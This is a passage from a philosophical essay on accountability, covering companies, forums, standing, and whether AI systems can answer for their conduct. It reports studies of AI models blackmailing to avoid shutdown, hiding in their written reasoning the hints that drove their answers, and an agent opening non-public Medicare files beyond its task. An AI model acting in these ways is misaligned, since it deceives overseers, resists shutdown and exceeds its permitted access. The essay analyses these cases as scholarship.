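Shoemaker grants that companies may have an equivalent of guilt, but he denies that they have an equivalent of remorse. He was living in New Orleans in 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and began an enormous oil spill. Everyone there was angry with BP, but nobody could find a satisfactory target for the anger. Some people boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before, so the boycott hurt the small businesses that owned them. Shoemaker thinks angry blame demands that the wrongdoer feel what it was like to be the victim. A company can apologise, pay and reform, but it cannot feel what the victim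 felt. He adds that there is nothing to find out about whether a company's apology is sincere, because the company has no feelings for the apology to express.

The claim about sincerity seems too strong. If internal emails showed that BP's directors had approved an apology and, at the same meeting, secretly cancelled the repairs it promised, we would learn something important about the apology. Shoemaker could rightly reply that we would have learned about BP's decisions and not its remorse, but a forum deciding whether to rely on an apology mainly needs to know about the decisions.

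The two sides largely agree about the answering role itself. Shoemaker holds that companies are answerable, because they can weigh reasons, act on them and respond to the question "Why did you do that?" But he denies that they are accountable in his narrower sense, which requires empathy. A forum doesn't need empathy from a company, just as it doesn't need it from the psychopathic pharmacist, because it asks for reasons, tests them and may require a change. A well-organised hospital can take part in all of that. The family may also want someone to be sorry. The medical director may well be, but the sorrow is hers and not the hospital's, even if the hospital authorised her to express it.

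Shoemaker says that human remorse shows a person is committed to doing better, because it is hard to fake and unpleasant to feel. A company might show a similar commitment by setting up a response that begins automatically whenever it does wrong and costs it a great deal in the short term. He concedes that this could make companies accountable to some extent, even in his sense, though they would have to do much more than they do now.

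## AI systems as candidates for the answering role

Suppose the hospital installs an AI system that reads laboratory reports and adjusts doses on its own. One night it halves the dose of a blood thinner because of a poor kidney result, and the patient's clot moves. The hospital, or the company that built the system, may have to answer for what happened. The system might help them answer, for instance by searching a year of dosing records for similar cases. To claim that the system could itself answer, so that the board could question it as it questioned the pharmacist, is to go further.

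People who write about "AI accountability" often treat these claims as one, although someone can think the hospital must answer without thinking the system can. Most of the literature is about people. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for applications of large language models, the AI systems that generate text. It describes four groups of actors, none of which includes the model itself: those who provide a model, those who build applications on it, those who put the applications to use, and those who oversee them.

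In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) seems to ask whether the AI itself can be accountable. He complains that too often we cannot question today's AI, discuss its answers with it or sanction it. But when he describes how accountable AI would work, the forum questions "a responsible party", such as the developers, about the AI. His proposals therefore mostly concern how people can answer for AI. He also discusses audits, in which real or simulated users test how a system behaves. An audit can reveal a great deal, but it is more like having an engineer inspect the infusion pump than calling the pharmacist to a hearing.

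Anyone can now question a chatbot and argue with its replies. It is harder to tell whether those replies amount to an account.

### The comparison with companies

Christian List, who developed the theory of group agents with Pettit, compares AI systems with companies in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Both can pursue goals and make a difference to the world without being human. If a company can be responsible for what it does, lacking a human mind isn't enough to rule out an AI system. List tentatively concludes that an AI system could qualify as a responsible agent if it met conditions much like Pettit's. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone else has taken on the liability.

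List's comparison removes a bad objection, but companies have an advantage over AI systems because their human members can answer for them. The hospital's medical director can understand an unexpected question from the family, look up the committee's minutes and ask the committee to change its policy. An AI system would have to do the equivalent itself. If an engineer speaks for it instead, we need to know whether she is reporting the system's reasons or giving her own, as we did with the pump's technician.

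Other writers argue that legal responsibility requires characteristics that AI systems lack, such as consciousness, free will or the capacity to deliberate. Waltermann (2021) describes and rejects this argument in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*. She argues that law is a social construct, so it can treat an AI system as responsible whatever its characteristics. She also denies that there is any "real" agency for the law to match. People would not necessarily escape responsibility by blaming the system, since the law could hold both responsible.

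This reply works for liability, which is most of what Waltermann means by responsibility. A court can sell a ship to pay a claimant, and a legislature could similarly require every AI system to have a fund for paying damages. But a law cannot make a system able to follow a question. Her opponents may also require too much, because the answering role does not obviously require free will, and it is disputed whether understanding a question requires consciousness. It is more useful to consider the abilities the role does require and look for evidence of each.

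### A late delivery after an earthquake

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) asks what software agents would need in order to give accounts and demand them from others. It imagines robots and drones from several countries helping after an earthquake, under the supervision of a human operator. One robot, S1, has to deliver supplies to an area where another, C3, is rescuing casualties. The route is too narrow for both, so S1 agrees to go another way, which will delay the delivery by an hour. It then meets an obstacle not on its map. Another robot has to clear the way, the supplies arrive several hours late, and the condition of the wounded gets much worse.

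The operator asks for an account, and S1 provides its planned route. The operator asks why it did not take a more direct one, and S1 replies that C3 was in the way. C3 confirms that it was carrying out a high-priority rescue. The operator then asks why S1 did not request a special mapping flight. S1 replies that its rule allows a request only if the mission has a priority above 5 and the map is at least a day old. The mission was important enough, but the map was only two hours old.

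The operator changes the rule for all the robots so that, following an earthquake, a map counts as out of date after one hour. She also sends a large drone with the urgent supplies and orders more frequent mapping, which means postponing the mapping drones' maintenance. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. Her supervisor investigates and finds that she should have consulted a technician, so in this story a person has to answer too.

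S1 does well at its hearing, where it reports facts, answers follow-up questions and cites the rule that stopped it from asking for a new map. But if the rule settled the matter, S1 had no discretion over the map, and Lindberg would tell the operator to question whoever wrote the rule. A pharmacist in S1's place might have argued that a two-hour-old map was good enough, or admitted that it was useless while buildings were still collapsing. Cranefield and Oren want agents to handle such questions, including "what if" questions about different rules, but leave this to future research.

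They also say that an accountable agent must keep a record, which they call a trace, of what it knew at each decision, what options it considered and why it chose as it did. It must then select the part the forum needs, because no human operator could read all of it.

### What good answers show about understanding

Language models already produce impressive answers about standards. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes a newspaper column about readers' moral problems. Americans who read both rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. But a model trained on human writing could produce good advice by imitating it, and the participants judged only the text.

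A board would learn more by asking about new cases, as it did with the pharmacist and the telephone rule. If the dosing system's answers about many such cases are consistent with one another, the board has the same kind of evidence that persuaded it the pharmacist understood. It would need a reason to accept that evidence for her but not for the system.

One possible reason is that people who can explain a rule can usually also apply it to some extent. We know much less about how far this holds for AI systems. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) recounts simulations in which AI systems with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Their written reasoning described the blackmail as unethical but necessary. Like some of the evidence about psychopaths, these results suggest that something can represent a standard well without being governed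 by it. That is a good reason not to put such a system in charge of doses, but it might still be able to answer questions about them.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In the earthquake story, engineers could check S1's reason by looking for the rule in its program. This is much harder with a language model. A log can record every order the dosing system issued, but any reasons in the log are more text from the same model and may not be what produced the orders.

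Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting one of the answers. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done so in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

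They also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to do this on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Sometimes it wrote a long argument for the wrong answer instead. These models are now old, and the figures may not hold for their successors, but they show that a model's fluent reasoning can leave out what determined its answer.

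Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

Nguyen and colleagues examined whether training can change the reasons a model gives. They trained three fairly small models on rules about fairness and cheating, and trained other versions on reversed, self-interested rules. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In some, an AI assistant discovers that its user is hiding an addiction from a partner and must decide whether to reveal it. Training on the reversed rules moved the stated reasons away from safety and towards self-interest in all three models, though general instructions to the model could suppress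 the effect or bring it out. They also found a systematic gap between the actions the models chose and the reasons they gave.

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless propose treating a model's stated reasons as its account. They call the model a "proxy actor" for the purpose of auditing and stress that they are not claiming it is a moral agent. In their view, even a reason composed afterwards is useful, because a forum judges the explanation it receives, not the hidden process behind it. Such a reason can help an auditor find out what the model learned from its training data, but it is less useful to a hospital trying to prevent the next error, which needs to know whether the kidney result or something else led to the lower dose.

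People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons, so it would be unfair to demand perfect self-knowledge from a machine. A forum may even be able to check a machine's reasons better than a person's. Nobody can rerun the pharmacist's decision with a normal kidney result to see whether she would still have halved the dose, but engineers can rerun the dosing system with one number changed, as long as they have kept the same version and inputs.

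### What models can report about themselves

A model's explanation would be more valuable if it drew on something only the model could access. Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He identified the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named the concept correctly about 20 per cent of the time. It could not have worked this out from its own earlier words, because the concept had not yet appeared in them.

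Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a model can recognise its conduct as its own. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a model's reply to a request about a painting, then asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model therefore seems to have checked the word against a record of its earlier states, which is roughly what we want from someone who says "I did that on purpose", although Lindsey could change that record to make the model accept a word it had not written.

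Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald reported a negative result in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 openly available models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The two sets of results concern different models and tasks, so both may be right. On this evidence, a board that asked a language model for its reasons would sometimes get information it could not get elsewhere, but would not know when it had done so.

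### Which AI system has to answer

The pharmacist who changed the dose comes to the hearing, but with an AI system it is less clear who or what should come. The board could mean the model, the large file of numbers that training produced. It could mean the running copy that handled this patient, with its own instructions and record of the task. Or it could mean the product the hospital bought, which combines the model with software, data and safety checks.

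The running copy has the best claim to have changed the dose, since it had the laboratory report and issued the order. But it usually stops when its task is finished. The board could start a new copy and give it the log, which would put it in a similar position to the pharmacist who lost her memory in the car crash. She can accept the logged decision as hers because, independently of the log, she is the same person who made it. But the new copy would read the log of a different model's decision in the same way, and might explain that decision just as readily.

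The model survives from one copy to the next, but a hospital may run hundreds of copies at once, and two of them could explain the same dose differently. Unless people set one up, a model has no procedure for deciding which copy speaks for it, as a hospital has for its employees. The product has continuity like a company's, but it changes often. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers and users keep updating these systems after release, so the version a regulator inspects may no longer be running a week later.

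The bigger difficulty is that a reason should commit the party that gives it. If the pharmacist promises the board that she will ring doctors in future, she will be on the ward tomorrow and can keep her promise. A running copy of an AI system can produce the same sentence, but this doesn't affect the other copies unless someone adds it to their instructions, memory or training. Engineers could perhaps build a system whose copies all consulted a shared record of past accounts, and either followed it or openly revised it. That system would resemble the committee that keeps track of its earlier judgments, and would be a better candidate for the answering role than any single copy.

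### Changing a system and sanctioning it

After a bad result, the hospital can restrict the dosing system, have the supplier retrain it, or switch it off. Kun lists "sanction by forum" and "updates to AI agent" as separate steps, although he allows that an update can sometimes be part of a sanction. The update is what matters for patients' safety, but the system can be updated without responding to the board's finding, just as a pump can be repaired without responding to one.

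A sanction can also work because an agent expects it. Cranefield and Oren suppose that a rational software agent would put more effort into tasks it was accountable for, to avoid penalties. This would be true if the penalty set back one of the agent's goals, and designers could give it such a goal. But that might be unwise. The systems in the blackmail simulations were trying to avoid a consequence, and a dosing system with the goal of staying switched on would have a motive to hide its mistakes. People have that motive too, but a hospital that can correct a machine directly has little reason to create it.

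In an intermediate case, the hospital gives the system the board's finding and explains that the doctor may know how large the clot is. If the system then alerts doctors in situations not covered by the finding but to which the same explanation applies, it has done more than a repaired pump could. At present, people would still have to make sure every copy received the finding.

### The Medicare breach

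A 2026 case shows who answers when an AI system does something nobody asked it to do. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files as well as public ones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates this to early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

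OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs, but did not notify the agency responsible until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for security tips. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government revealed the breach later that month and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response. A parliamentary inquiry then called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney in his place and began his evidence on 6 October with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

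The seven elements of accountability apply quite well to OpenAI, but hardly at all to its agent.

| Element | OpenAI | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relationship | The company appears before a committee of 12 members of parliament and senators | The committee has no dealings with it |
| 2. Obligation to come forward | The committee calls Altman, and Kwon comes, largely under public pressure | None |
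| 3. Explaining and justifying | Kwon explains the late notice but does not defend it | Its logs help to show what it did |
| 4. Own conduct | How the company tested and monitored the agent, and when it told Australia | The breach itself |
| 5. Questions | Members ask why OpenAI did not contact ministers directly | The committee does not question it |
| 6. Judgment | The committee's chair calls the incident "utterly unacceptable" | OpenAI classes the behaviour as unintended |
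| 7. Consequences | Bad publicity, and the prospect of new laws | OpenAI changes how it trains and monitors its models |

Kwon mostly addressed the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it was better to share partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training, and that it had reported another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours.

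These are a company's reasons for its own conduct, and Kwon was well placed to give them. Like the technician who explains how she maintained the pump, he was explaining his own side's conduct. He was not giving the agent's reasons for opening the files, and could only call its behaviour accidental. OpenAI could have given a new copy of the model the log, asked it to explain the breach, and tested the explanation by repeating the task with different instructions. That might have been useful evidence, but the committee would not have known whether the party explaining was the one that had opened the files, and the copy could not have promised anything for the other copies.

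AI systems did help people answer. OpenAI said publicly that its models were helping it review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Employees could not read that much themselves, so without this help the company might be unable to say what its agents had done. If the models missed something, the people who relied on them would still have to answer for it.

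The direct consequences for OpenAI were slight. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report on the news aggregator Head Topics, says police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the company was not expected to face any consequences. Bovens would count the public embarrassment as a consequence. The case is more doubtful on Lindberg's stricter test, since Altman stayed away, apparently without penalty.

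In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that companies will have to disclose such breaches, and that a new regulator will evaluate models and be able to impose significant penalties. The government planned to introduce the legislation in 2027 and was considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Under such an offence, a court could convict a company without deciding what the system intended, or whether it could intend anything.

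The government had to explain itself too. On 23 November it gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. They showed that nobody had noticed OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and that the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after that email.

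## What the forum must be able and entitled to do

Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI reported it. Until then, OpenAI could have explained its conduct, but no forum knew to ask. So accountability can fail even when the actor is able to answer. The forum may be unable to do its part, or it may lack standing, the right to call this actor to answer for this conduct. Some forums have both the ability and the right but don't use them.

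### What a forum has to be able to do

The review board needs information to ask the pharmacist useful questions. If the dispensing software's supplier refuses to release the log, the board knows only what she chooses to mention. The board must also understand what it receives. Three accountants could read the log without realising that a poor kidney result matters for a patient on a blood thinner, and they would then be unable to judge her explanation.

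Judging can go wrong in a less obvious way, because a board can be inconsistent in the same way as the committee that rejected the alerts. One majority might find that the doctor was free to take a call and another that the pharmacist had time to make one, yet a third might clear the pharmacist of carelessness. The board then can't give the patient's family a coherent reason for clearing her.

Someone also has to bring about the consequences. Bovens notes that many audit offices depend on parliament to press the minister, who then has to press the head of the agency. Either parliament or the minister can let the matter drop.

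A forum that lacks an ability can often rely on someone who has it. The accountants could ask an independent kidney specialist to advise them, much as an intermediary can help a defendant. But expertise alone does not give someone standing. If the pharmacist's neighbour were a retired kidney specialist who had obtained the log, he could question her expertly and ruin her reputation by writing to the newspapers, but she would not owe him an explanation.

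The political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, make the same point about states. They argue that accountability requires information and sanctions, but that both presuppose norms about who is entitled to call the powerful to account. They reject the common description of one state's use of force against another as holding it accountable, because force can restrain a state even if no one has the authority to judge it.

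### Where standing comes from

The hospital may question the pharmacist because it gave her the power to change doses. The patient may ask for her reasons because the dose affected him. Her fellow pharmacists may ask because they share her profession and its standards, and Duff thinks citizens can owe one another answers in a similar way. The law may give standing to a body with none of these connections to her, such as a coroner's court. It also often turns an informal claim into a formal right, as when a statute lets a patient make a complaint that the tribunal must hear.

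These grounds can entitle people to ask different questions. The hospital may ask whether she followed its purchasing policy, but the patient has no right to ask this. None of these grounds entitles anyone to ask about her marriage, even if the answers would prevent some errors, as Darwall's argument about authority allows.

In Grant and Keohane's delegation model, people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it, while in their participation model they answer to those affected by their decisions. National elections satisfy both models, because voters give a government its power and live under its laws. At the international level, the people who delegate power are often not the people affected by its use.

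Grant and Keohane's main example is the World Bank. Governments created it and fund it, and the major financial powers control its executive board through weighted voting. Grant and Keohane write that senior officials who seriously antagonise the US government, as the chief economist Joseph Stiglitz did, have to resign, and that this is as it should be on the delegation model. But poor people affected by the Bank's projects delegated nothing to it and cannot dismiss its officials. Campaigners therefore call the Bank unaccountable, while its officials reply that they answer to governments and that the campaigners answer to nobody. Both sides may have their facts right, because their disagreement is about who is entitled to an answer.

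Even within the delegation model, officials can owe different kinds of answer. An official who is simply a principal's agent must show that she did what the principal wanted. A trustee, whose office gives her discretion, can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within her powers and served the purposes of the office.

It is hard to say how much a decision must affect people to give them a claim on those who make it. *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (Rubenstein, 2024) states the principle that all and only those whom a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. Grant and Keohane object that if being affected were sufficient, anyone who buys petrol could take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Requiring a significant effect would exclude some motorists,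 but there is no agreed way to measure significance. The objection is stronger against a right to help make decisions than against a right to hear the reasons for them. OPEC could publish a justification and take questions from motorists' representatives, even though it could not seat a billion motorists.

Being affected by someone's power matters most as a basis for holding them accountable when the people affected did not delegate that power. Factory workers in Vietnam did not give Nike its power over them, and Nike had not necessarily broken any law when activists criticised its suppliers' sweatshops in the 1990s. If only principals could hold Nike accountable, its shareholders would have that right, but not the workers who endured the miserable conditions.

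### Hypocrites and accomplices

A forum can lose its standing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) begins with a radio interview in which the Israeli ambassador to Britain said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen (2007) holds that someone can agree with that statement and still find the condemnation repugnant when it comes from a particular speaker. Condemning an act involves more than expressing a moral opinion about it, and a person may not be in a position to condemn it.

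Cohen describes two ways to challenge someone's right to condemn, which he calls "Look who's talking!" and "You're involved in it yourself". The first would apply if the chair of the review board had often changed doses without ringing anyone. The second would apply if he had told the pharmacists to stop ringing because the calls annoyed the doctors.

The charge of involvement is more damaging. A hypocritical chair can still listen fairly to the pharmacist's reasons, even if she resents hearing criticism from him. But if he gave the instruction, it is part of her defence, so he would be judging an accusation against himself. Grant and Keohane see an advantage of representative government in the fact that people who leave decisions to representatives can judge those decisions without being implicated in them. A parliamentary committee that approves a minister's position before she goes to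 Brussels gives up some of that advantage.

A later article that borrows Cohen's title, *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen himself had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation, because his own was ungrounded and motivated by anger. This makes the idea of standing too broad. A condemnation without good grounds is mistaken no matter who makes it, and the patient's daughter still has a right to an explanation when she is furious.

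### Can a court try someone the state has wronged?

Duff applies a similar idea to criminal courts. Vogt's *Standing to Punish* quotes a 2001 passage in which Duff imagines a defendant whom the community has excluded from an adequate share of its goods without recognising that this wronged him. Duff suggests that this man could justly say that "the court lacks the standing to call him to answer". The court condemns him on behalf of a community that has never answered to him for its own conduct. Unlike the pharmacist after her stroke, he understands the charge and could reply to it. Duff's argument is that the court may not be entitled to ask him for a reply, which is a separate matter from his right to silence.

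Faron Ray's *In Their Name* (2025) calls this the compromised standing claim and notes that it applies even to marginalised offenders guilty of murder and assault. The problem extends beyond Duff's theory, which treats punishment as communicating blame. Duus-Otterström and Kelly's *Injustice and the Right to Punish* (2025) argues that it threatens any theory that makes the right to punish depend on the state's political legitimacy.

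Vogt observes that the argument applies whether or not the man did wrong, so the court's lack of standing does not make him innocent. If he robbed a neighbour, she can demand an explanation even if the court cannot, but the law gives her hardly any means of doing so. In *The Moral Ambiguity of Public Prosecution*, Mendlow points out that theft and assault are in the first instance wrongs against individuals, yet American law does not allow victims to begin a prosecution or intervene in one. The state claims exclusive standing, which Mendlow thinks is probably justified on balance. If the state loses that standing, the robber may owe an answer that no criminal court is entitled to hear.

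Ray argues that the state's position is stronger than this suggests, because it acts in its people's name. When one party holds another to account on behalf of a third, its own hypocrisy and complicity do not by themselves undermine its standing. The chair who never rings doctors could therefore still question the pharmacist on behalf of patients. This is persuasive for the chair, since the patients had no part in his bad habits, but less so for a democracy whose citizens voted for the policies that excluded the defendant. The court could perhaps speak only for the citizens who had not wronged him, but it would struggle to identify them.

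*Who's Still Standing?* (2006), a comment on Duff, accepts that a state's loss of standing is an important issue but finds the analogy with individuals problematic, and asks when and how a state could lose its standing. A housing department may have treated a defendant disgracefully for years, while the judge who sentences him has never met him. Her clean record would be enough to give her standing if she spoke only for herself, but she sentences him in the name of the same state.

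A court could avoid the problem by giving up blame and acting only to prevent harm, but it would then be managing the defendant instead of calling him to answer. Duff's own view suggests a better remedy. He holds that anyone who calls a person to answer must be ready to answer to that person in turn. If the court let the defendant raise his exclusion and the government had to reply, they would have a much stronger claim to hear his answer about the robbery.

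### Forums that do not use their powers

A forum may have every ability and an undisputed right to ask, yet choose not to use them. Schillemans and Busuioc (2015), in *Predicting Public Sector Accountability*, report that studies of public bodies have repeatedly found "drifting forums", which for no obvious reason choose not to hold their agents to account. Principal–agent theory leads researchers to expect the problem to lie with the agent, who may drift away from what the principal wants.

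They look for explanations in the theory's assumptions, one of which is that a principal cares what its agent does. But an unpaid member of a hospital board may gain nothing from reading three hundred pages of dispensing records. She may also trust the pharmacists, or dread an argument with them. If the board isn't reading the pharmacists' reports, requiring longer ones won't solve the problem.

A board that studies the log, questions the pharmacist and decides not to penalize her has done its job, so a forum that imposes no penalty has not necessarily drifted. To judge whether one has, an observer needs to know whether it asked anything, which a count of its sanctions doesn't show.

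### Answering to someone else

Sometimes an actor who ignores one forum is trying to satisfy another. Suppose the pharmacist stops filling in the board's forms to make time to deliver drugs by noon, because the ward doctors complain when they arrive later. The board sees the missing forms and concludes that she answers to nobody. O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014), in *Accountability and its Metaphors*, think that much apparent unaccountability arises this way, because people at work face many conflicting expectations and the official forum cannot see some of the relationships in which they answer to others. The usual remedy is a harsher penalty or a bigger reward, which does not address the doctors' complaints.

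O'Kelly and Dubnick also argue that people who call others unaccountable are very often trying to impose a relationship in which they alone are in charge. The suspicion is sometimes fair, but it doesn't show that the alternative forum is good enough. The doctors may be delighted with the pharmacist while the patient, who has the best claim to an explanation, gets none. If the doctors only grumble and never ask for the pharmacist's reasons, it is doubtful that she is accountable to them in Bovens's sense.

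Forums can conflict openly too. The hospital may want fewer calls to busy doctors, while the professional tribunal expects a call before every change of dose. Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Conflictual Accountability*, surveyed the heads of public agencies in seven countries, who experienced such conflicts as a major challenge. Where demands conflicted more, ministers and other principals tried harder to control their agencies, and the agencies did more to build support among outside groups. Both sides also had more contact and processed more information. A survey cannot show which came first, since an agency that courts outside support may provoke its minister, or pressure from the minister may lead the agency to seek that support. But the extra contact suggests that an actor is not always free to play conflicting forums off against each other.

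### Sanctions on behalf of others

The people with the best claim to an answer often lack the power to insist on one. In *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein starts from a standard model in which holding someone accountable includes sanctioning them if they fail to meet their obligations without a justification or excuse. Weak parties cannot sanction strong ones, so on this model they cannot hold them accountable. Rubenstein does not expect inequality to disappear soon, so she proposes a second-best arrangement called surrogate accountability, in which a third party imposes the sanction on the weaker party's behalf.

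Suppose a charity reports that a clothing brand's supplier locks its fire exits, and shoppers in Europe boycott the brand. The boycott clearly has three of Bovens's seven elements: it concerns the brand's own conduct in choosing a supplier, the shoppers judge that conduct, and the brand loses sales. A fourth element, the relationship, is present in an altered form, because the workers have the claim and the shoppers have the power. The other three are missing, since the brand has no obligation to come forward, it need not explain or justify anything, and nobody has to ask it a question.

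A surrogate can preserve more than this. If the charity persuades a parliamentary committee to summon the brand's chief executive, all seven elements may be present between her and the committee. But the workers are still absent from the hearing and may never learn what she said.

Rubenstein thinks surrogate accountability has some advantages but is usually worse than the standard kind, and that we should judge it by different criteria. One advantage may be that the workers do not have to risk their jobs by confronting anyone. A serious disadvantage is that surrogates can get the workers' interests wrong. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2013) report that most private schemes that promote labour rights across borders rely on consumers and activists to hold decision-makers to account on workers' behalf. They also report that the intended beneficiaries sometimes do not welcome the results. Shoppers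 might, for example, force a factory to abolish overtime that the workers needed to pay their rent. The charity could reduce this risk by asking the workers what they want to know, putting their questions to the brand and reporting back the replies.

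## What happens when no one can fill the role

A forum may have the evidence, the expertise and the right to ask, and still have nobody suitable to question. Suppose the hospital's AI dosing system halves a dose, a nurse gives the lower dose, and the patient's clot moves. The board learns that someone approved the order, but forty people share the login, so it doesn't know whom to call. Or it knows that the pharmacist approved it, but she has since had a severe stroke and cannot follow a question. It might call the hospital's AI safety lead, who never had access to the system or the power to switch it off. Or it might reprimand the nurse, who gave the dose on the chart.

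These cases need different remedies, though people might describe all of them as cases in which nobody could answer. Separate logins would let the board identify whoever approves the next order, but they would not help with the pharmacist, who needs someone to stand in for her. The safety lead needs access to the system and the authority to stop it. The nurse needs the board to withdraw its reprimand and question someone else.

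### Many hands

The difficulty of deciding who should answer for a hospital's decisions is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. A standard example from technology is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor investigation of earlier accidents as contributing factors. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person because each failure might have been harmless without the others.

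This makes it hard to divide up the blame, but someone can still fill the answering role. A programmer could have explained the code, and the manufacturer could have explained why it did so little about the first reports. But the forum has too many people to question and may not know who they are.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability through four barriers, one of which was many hands. She later helped revise the argument for machine learning, in which a system learns from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. The revised version, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), points out that machine learning adds more hands, such as the people who chose the data and those who selected the final model. A small firm may also build a medical product on a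 model that a large company trained for general use. If the product discriminates against some patients, it may be unclear which company should have foreseen this.

Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards that nobody has to answer for. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses one, its developers can say that some mistakes were inevitable, although people decided that this error rate was good enough.

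People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this with blaming the bullet for a shooting. Training a tumour detector on the same data in a different order can noticeably change how well it performs, so developers may attribute a missed tumour to chance. Cooper and colleagues observe that a developer can switch between excuses. The developer can tell the patient that the mistake is within the system's expected error rate, call it a bug if the patient does not accept that, and return to the error rate if the patient rejects that too.

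The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use the licence to disclaim liability for harm. Some refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems because the details are trade secrets. Others blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

They do not think these barriers are permanent. Computer scientists could have excused discriminatory algorithms as the unavoidable result of biased data, but many set out to reduce the discrimination. This is encouraging because it shows that researchers came to expect more of their systems, but it doesn't show that anyone answered to the people those systems had harmed.

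### Crumple zones and sinks

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can absorb the blame for an accident involving technology they had only limited control over. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to two fairly junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours in planes that pilots mainly monitor. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The nose rose so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which then sounded again whenever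 a pilot correctly began to lower the nose. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish accepts that the pilots made serious mistakes, but she objects that the coverage played down the role of the people who designed the controls and relied on pilots to take over suddenly in an emergency, which humans do badly.

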